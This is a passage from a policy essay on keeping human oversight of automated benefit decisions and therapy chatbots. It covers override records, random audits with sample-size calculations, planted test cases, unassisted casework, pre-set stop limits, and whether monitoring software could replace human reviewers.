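Allegheny County's screeners showed that staff with a usable override can reject some faulty scores. The override is more valuable if staff record why they used it. Farrell's team asked caseworkers which of the software's errors they had to correct by hand, and their answers helped the team find bugs. A written record would give an agency the same information without waiting for outsiders to ask.

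Recording why staff override the software takes little staff time. If they overrode 1,000 results a year and spent three minutes explaining each, it would take 50 hours. The agency could then publish how often staff raised, lowered or kept the software's result, broken down by office and type of case. According to MACPAC, a federal rule now taking effect requires health plans to publish figures on their approval decisions, but readers can't tell from a high refusal rate whether clinicians ever disagree with the software.

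An override rate is also easy to misread, because a rate near zero may mean either that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking its results. A high rate may come from bad software or from staff who favour certain applicants, as in Boston's housing office. An auditor has to re-examine some of the results that staff accepted, as well as those they changed, to tell these explanations apart. Managers should not set a target for overrides, because staff can meet it by changing results that were right.

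### Audit random cases

An audit sample must include decisions that nobody appealed, and even a modest sample can reveal errors. Suppose 5 percent of an agency's adverse decisions are wrong. The chance that 59 randomly chosen decisions are all correct is 0.95 to the 59th power, or just under 5 percent, so an auditor who checks that many has just over a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error.

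One error proves that the system makes mistakes but says little about how often. To estimate a 5 percent rate to within one percentage point, with 95 percent confidence, the agency needs about 1,825 cases:

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 1,825

Checking 1,825 cases at 45 minutes each takes 1,369 hours, or about 0.9 of a 1,500-hour staff-year. Halving the margin of error requires four times as many cases.

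| What the agency wants | Random cases | Hours | Staff-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 95% chance of finding an error | 59 | 44 | 0.03 |
| The error rate to within 2 points | 457 | 343 | 0.2 |
| To within 1 point | 1,825 | 1,369 | 0.9 |
| To within half a point | 7,300 | 5,475 | 3.7 |

The 457-case audit would cost about $17,000 at $50 an hour, a small fraction of the $600,000 saving it would check. In the invented agency, cutting the reviewers from ten to two raised the share of wrong refusals from about 3 to 8 percent, and the audit would very probably detect an increase of that size.

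Auditors need larger samples to find rare errors. If an error affects one decision in 100, an auditor who checks 59 cases will more likely than not find none, and would need to check 299 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. An agency that worries about a particular group, such as disabled applicants, should take a separate sample from that group.

SNAP already audits refused, ended and suspended cases, whether or not anyone appealed. In fiscal 2023, 17 percent of these decisions were wrong, according to USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates*. The headline rate was 44.5 percent because it also includes late decisions, unclear letters and other procedural faults. FRAC treats the headline rate as the share of people wrongly denied, which overstates the problem. But FRAC also points out that the audit understates wrongful denials in one way, because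 it counts a refusal as correct when the applicant couldn't get through to a caseworker for an interview.

An auditor who reads only the file will repeat mistakes like that. The 45 minutes should allow time to phone the applicant.

Audits can also find faults in both caseworkers' work and software. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) estimated from a sample that California had wrongly renewed or ended Medicaid coverage for 78,853 of about 1.83 million people, or 4.3 percent. It recommended more training for caseworkers and repairs to the computer system.

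### Plant known errors

Besides using random audits to measure how many errors get past reviewers, a manager can plant known errors to measure how many they catch. The manager adds made-up cases to the ordinary queue, each with a wrong wage figure or a missing exemption, without telling reviewers which ones they are. The manager also blocks any letters these cases would trigger.

Laboratories do something similar by testing screeners on slides with a known diagnosis. Paxton reports that Moriarty thought this had done little for quality, though people "have gotten a lot better at taking the test". The slides had to be clear enough for experts to agree on, so they were easier than daily work, and screeners knew they were being tested. If the test cases were unannounced, screeners wouldn't know which ones they were, but the cases would still be easier than daily work. Planted cases are also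 likely to contain errors that somebody has already thought of.

Small samples are also unreliable. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could be from about 56 to 94 percent. A team's results on 200 such cases would give the team's rate to within about six points, though reviewing them at 45 minutes each takes 150 hours. Managers should therefore use the test to judge the team's workload and training, not to rank or punish individuals.

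### Keep some casework unassisted

The evidence on deskilling is strong enough to justify a precaution. In a random 5 percent of cases, an agency could withhold the software's result until staff have made their own decision. This would give staff practice, and an auditor could examine the cases in which staff and the software disagreed to see which was right.

In the invented agency, handling 5,000 decisions by hand takes 2,500 hours a year, or 5 percent of the staff time saved, and costs $125,000. Nobody knows whether 5 percent is enough to preserve skill, or whether new caseworkers need much more practice than experienced ones. An agency could have new staff decide 50 percent of their cases by hand and lower the share as their audited results improve.

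Managers will want to drop this measure whenever a backlog grows, but that is also when the agency may soon need people who can work without the software. Applicants could also fairly object that some of them would wait longer so that staff can be trained. The agency can reduce this burden by releasing the software's result as soon as the caseworker has decided and by correcting any mistake before it takes effect.

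### Decide in advance when to stop

In August 2023 CMS warned every state about the fault in household renewals. By late September, 30 states had reported it and paused procedural terminations for the people affected, according to the American Hospital Association (2023). In New York, about 70,000 people had lost coverage. The state restored it for another 12 months and had staff assess family members individually until contractors could fix the software, PBS reported.

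These states stopped only after the harm had occurred and federal officials had intervened. An agency could stop sooner if it set an error limit in advance. Suppose it audits 100 random adverse decisions a month and stops issuing them automatically if ten or more are wrong. If the true error rate stays at 5 percent, chance alone would trigger a stop about once in three years. If the rate doubles to 10 percent, the agency has a 55 percent chance of stopping each month, so it would usually stop within two or three months. A lower limit would catch the increase faster but cause more false alarms. The audit would take 900 hours a year.

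In the invented agency, software saves 50,000 hours a year, so stopping it entirely would require about 33 more people to do the work, and employing them permanently would use up the entire saving. The agency can avoid this by deciding which parts of the automation to stop. If software keeps approving claims and payments continue, staff have to take over only the adverse decisions. At half an hour each, 20,000 of those a year would need about seven people, who could do reviews and unassisted casework the rest of the time.

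While the system is stopped, some people who no longer qualify would be paid. That gives officials a reason to explain away a bad audit, so the power to stop the system should belong to someone whose budget does not depend on it. The limit also has to cover more than payment errors, because a limit on those alone would have missed most of the harm in Indiana.

### Staff the chatbot

A therapy chatbot has no caseworker to hand users over to, so the service needs to name a licensed clinician who is responsible for it. That clinician should be able to read conversations if users consent, contact someone in danger and switch off a feature. One clinician could be blamed for failures affecting 100,000 users but could do little to prevent them, so the service should also state how many users each clinician covers and who takes over at night.

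An automated service needs a tested way for users to reach a person. Staff can pose as users in distress at different hours and time how long it takes to reach someone.

A service that cites a trial, such as Therabot's, as evidence that its chatbot is safe should start by monitoring conversations about as closely as in the trial, and relax this only as its own evidence accumulates. If staff read 3,000 random conversations and find no dangerous reply, probably fewer than about one in 1,000 conversations contains one. At five minutes per conversation and $50 an hour, the reading costs $12,500. The count should start again after any change to the underlying model or its instructions, such as Tessa's upgrade, because the earlier conversations came from what is in effect a different product.

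Some users will also say less if they know a stranger may read their conversations, a drawback that doesn't appear in a budget.

### The case for fewer people

All these measures take staff time, and people also make many mistakes. Public employees certify SNAP cases, yet 17 percent of the adverse decisions in the 2023 audit were wrong. If software got only 5 percent of such decisions wrong, applicants would be better off with it even if nobody reviewed its refusals. Human assessors can also be inconsistent, as Australia's old aged care system suggests.

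This is a good argument for automating some decisions, but only an agency that has audited its software and staff in the same way can use it. If the audit shows that reviewers miss most errors or change as many right answers as wrong ones, the agency should stop paying for that review. It would do better to spend the money on a smaller team with more time per case, or on helping people appeal.

Long waits are a harder problem. Georgetown CCF reports that in the median state, 21.9 percent of new Medicaid applications processed in early 2026 had taken more than 30 days, up from 11.5 percent the quarter before. Callers in Hawaii waited 193 minutes on average. For someone who needs medicine, a long delay can do as much harm as a refusal. States' workload will grow from 2027, when they face new work requirements and more frequent renewals.

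Staff could instead use the 1,369 hours in the one-point audit to process about 2,700 applications, at half an hour each. A full review of 20,000 refusals takes 15,000 hours, enough for 30,000 applications. Long queues are therefore a serious argument against having people review everything, but not much of one against auditing a sample. They also strengthen the case for automatic approvals, which shorten the queue without refusing anyone. States could automate more approvals, since only 15 use verified income data from SNAP to enrol people in Medicaid or renew their coverage, according to KFF's *Medicaid and CHIP Eligibility, Enrollment, and Renewal Policies*.

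Automated monitoring might replace some reviewers. Will reports that Rojas, an Agriculture Department official, proposed this for IT and security, but would let AI agents run without a person only where an agency had a strong system for managing risk and had analysed its networks. In a benefit office, software could examine every decision, which no human team has time to do. It could raise an alarm if refusals doubled in one county, or if the reason in a letter contradicted the file. A second AI model could reread each refusal in seconds.

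But an alarm triggered by sudden changes misses a fault that was there from the start. GAO found that some states had broken Medicaid's renewal rules even before the pandemic, so their past results were a poor standard of comparison. A second model that reads the same file also lacks any information missing from it, such as the fact that the applicant was in hospital when the form arrived. It may also overlook the same things as the first model.

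An agency can test whether monitoring software could replace some of its reviewers. It can give both the same planted errors, and have human auditors phone a random sample of the people whose refusals the software approved. If the software catches more errors than the reviewers do, and the auditors find few that it missed, the agency can reasonably employ fewer reviewers. It would still need the auditors, because without them it could not tell when the software stopped working well.
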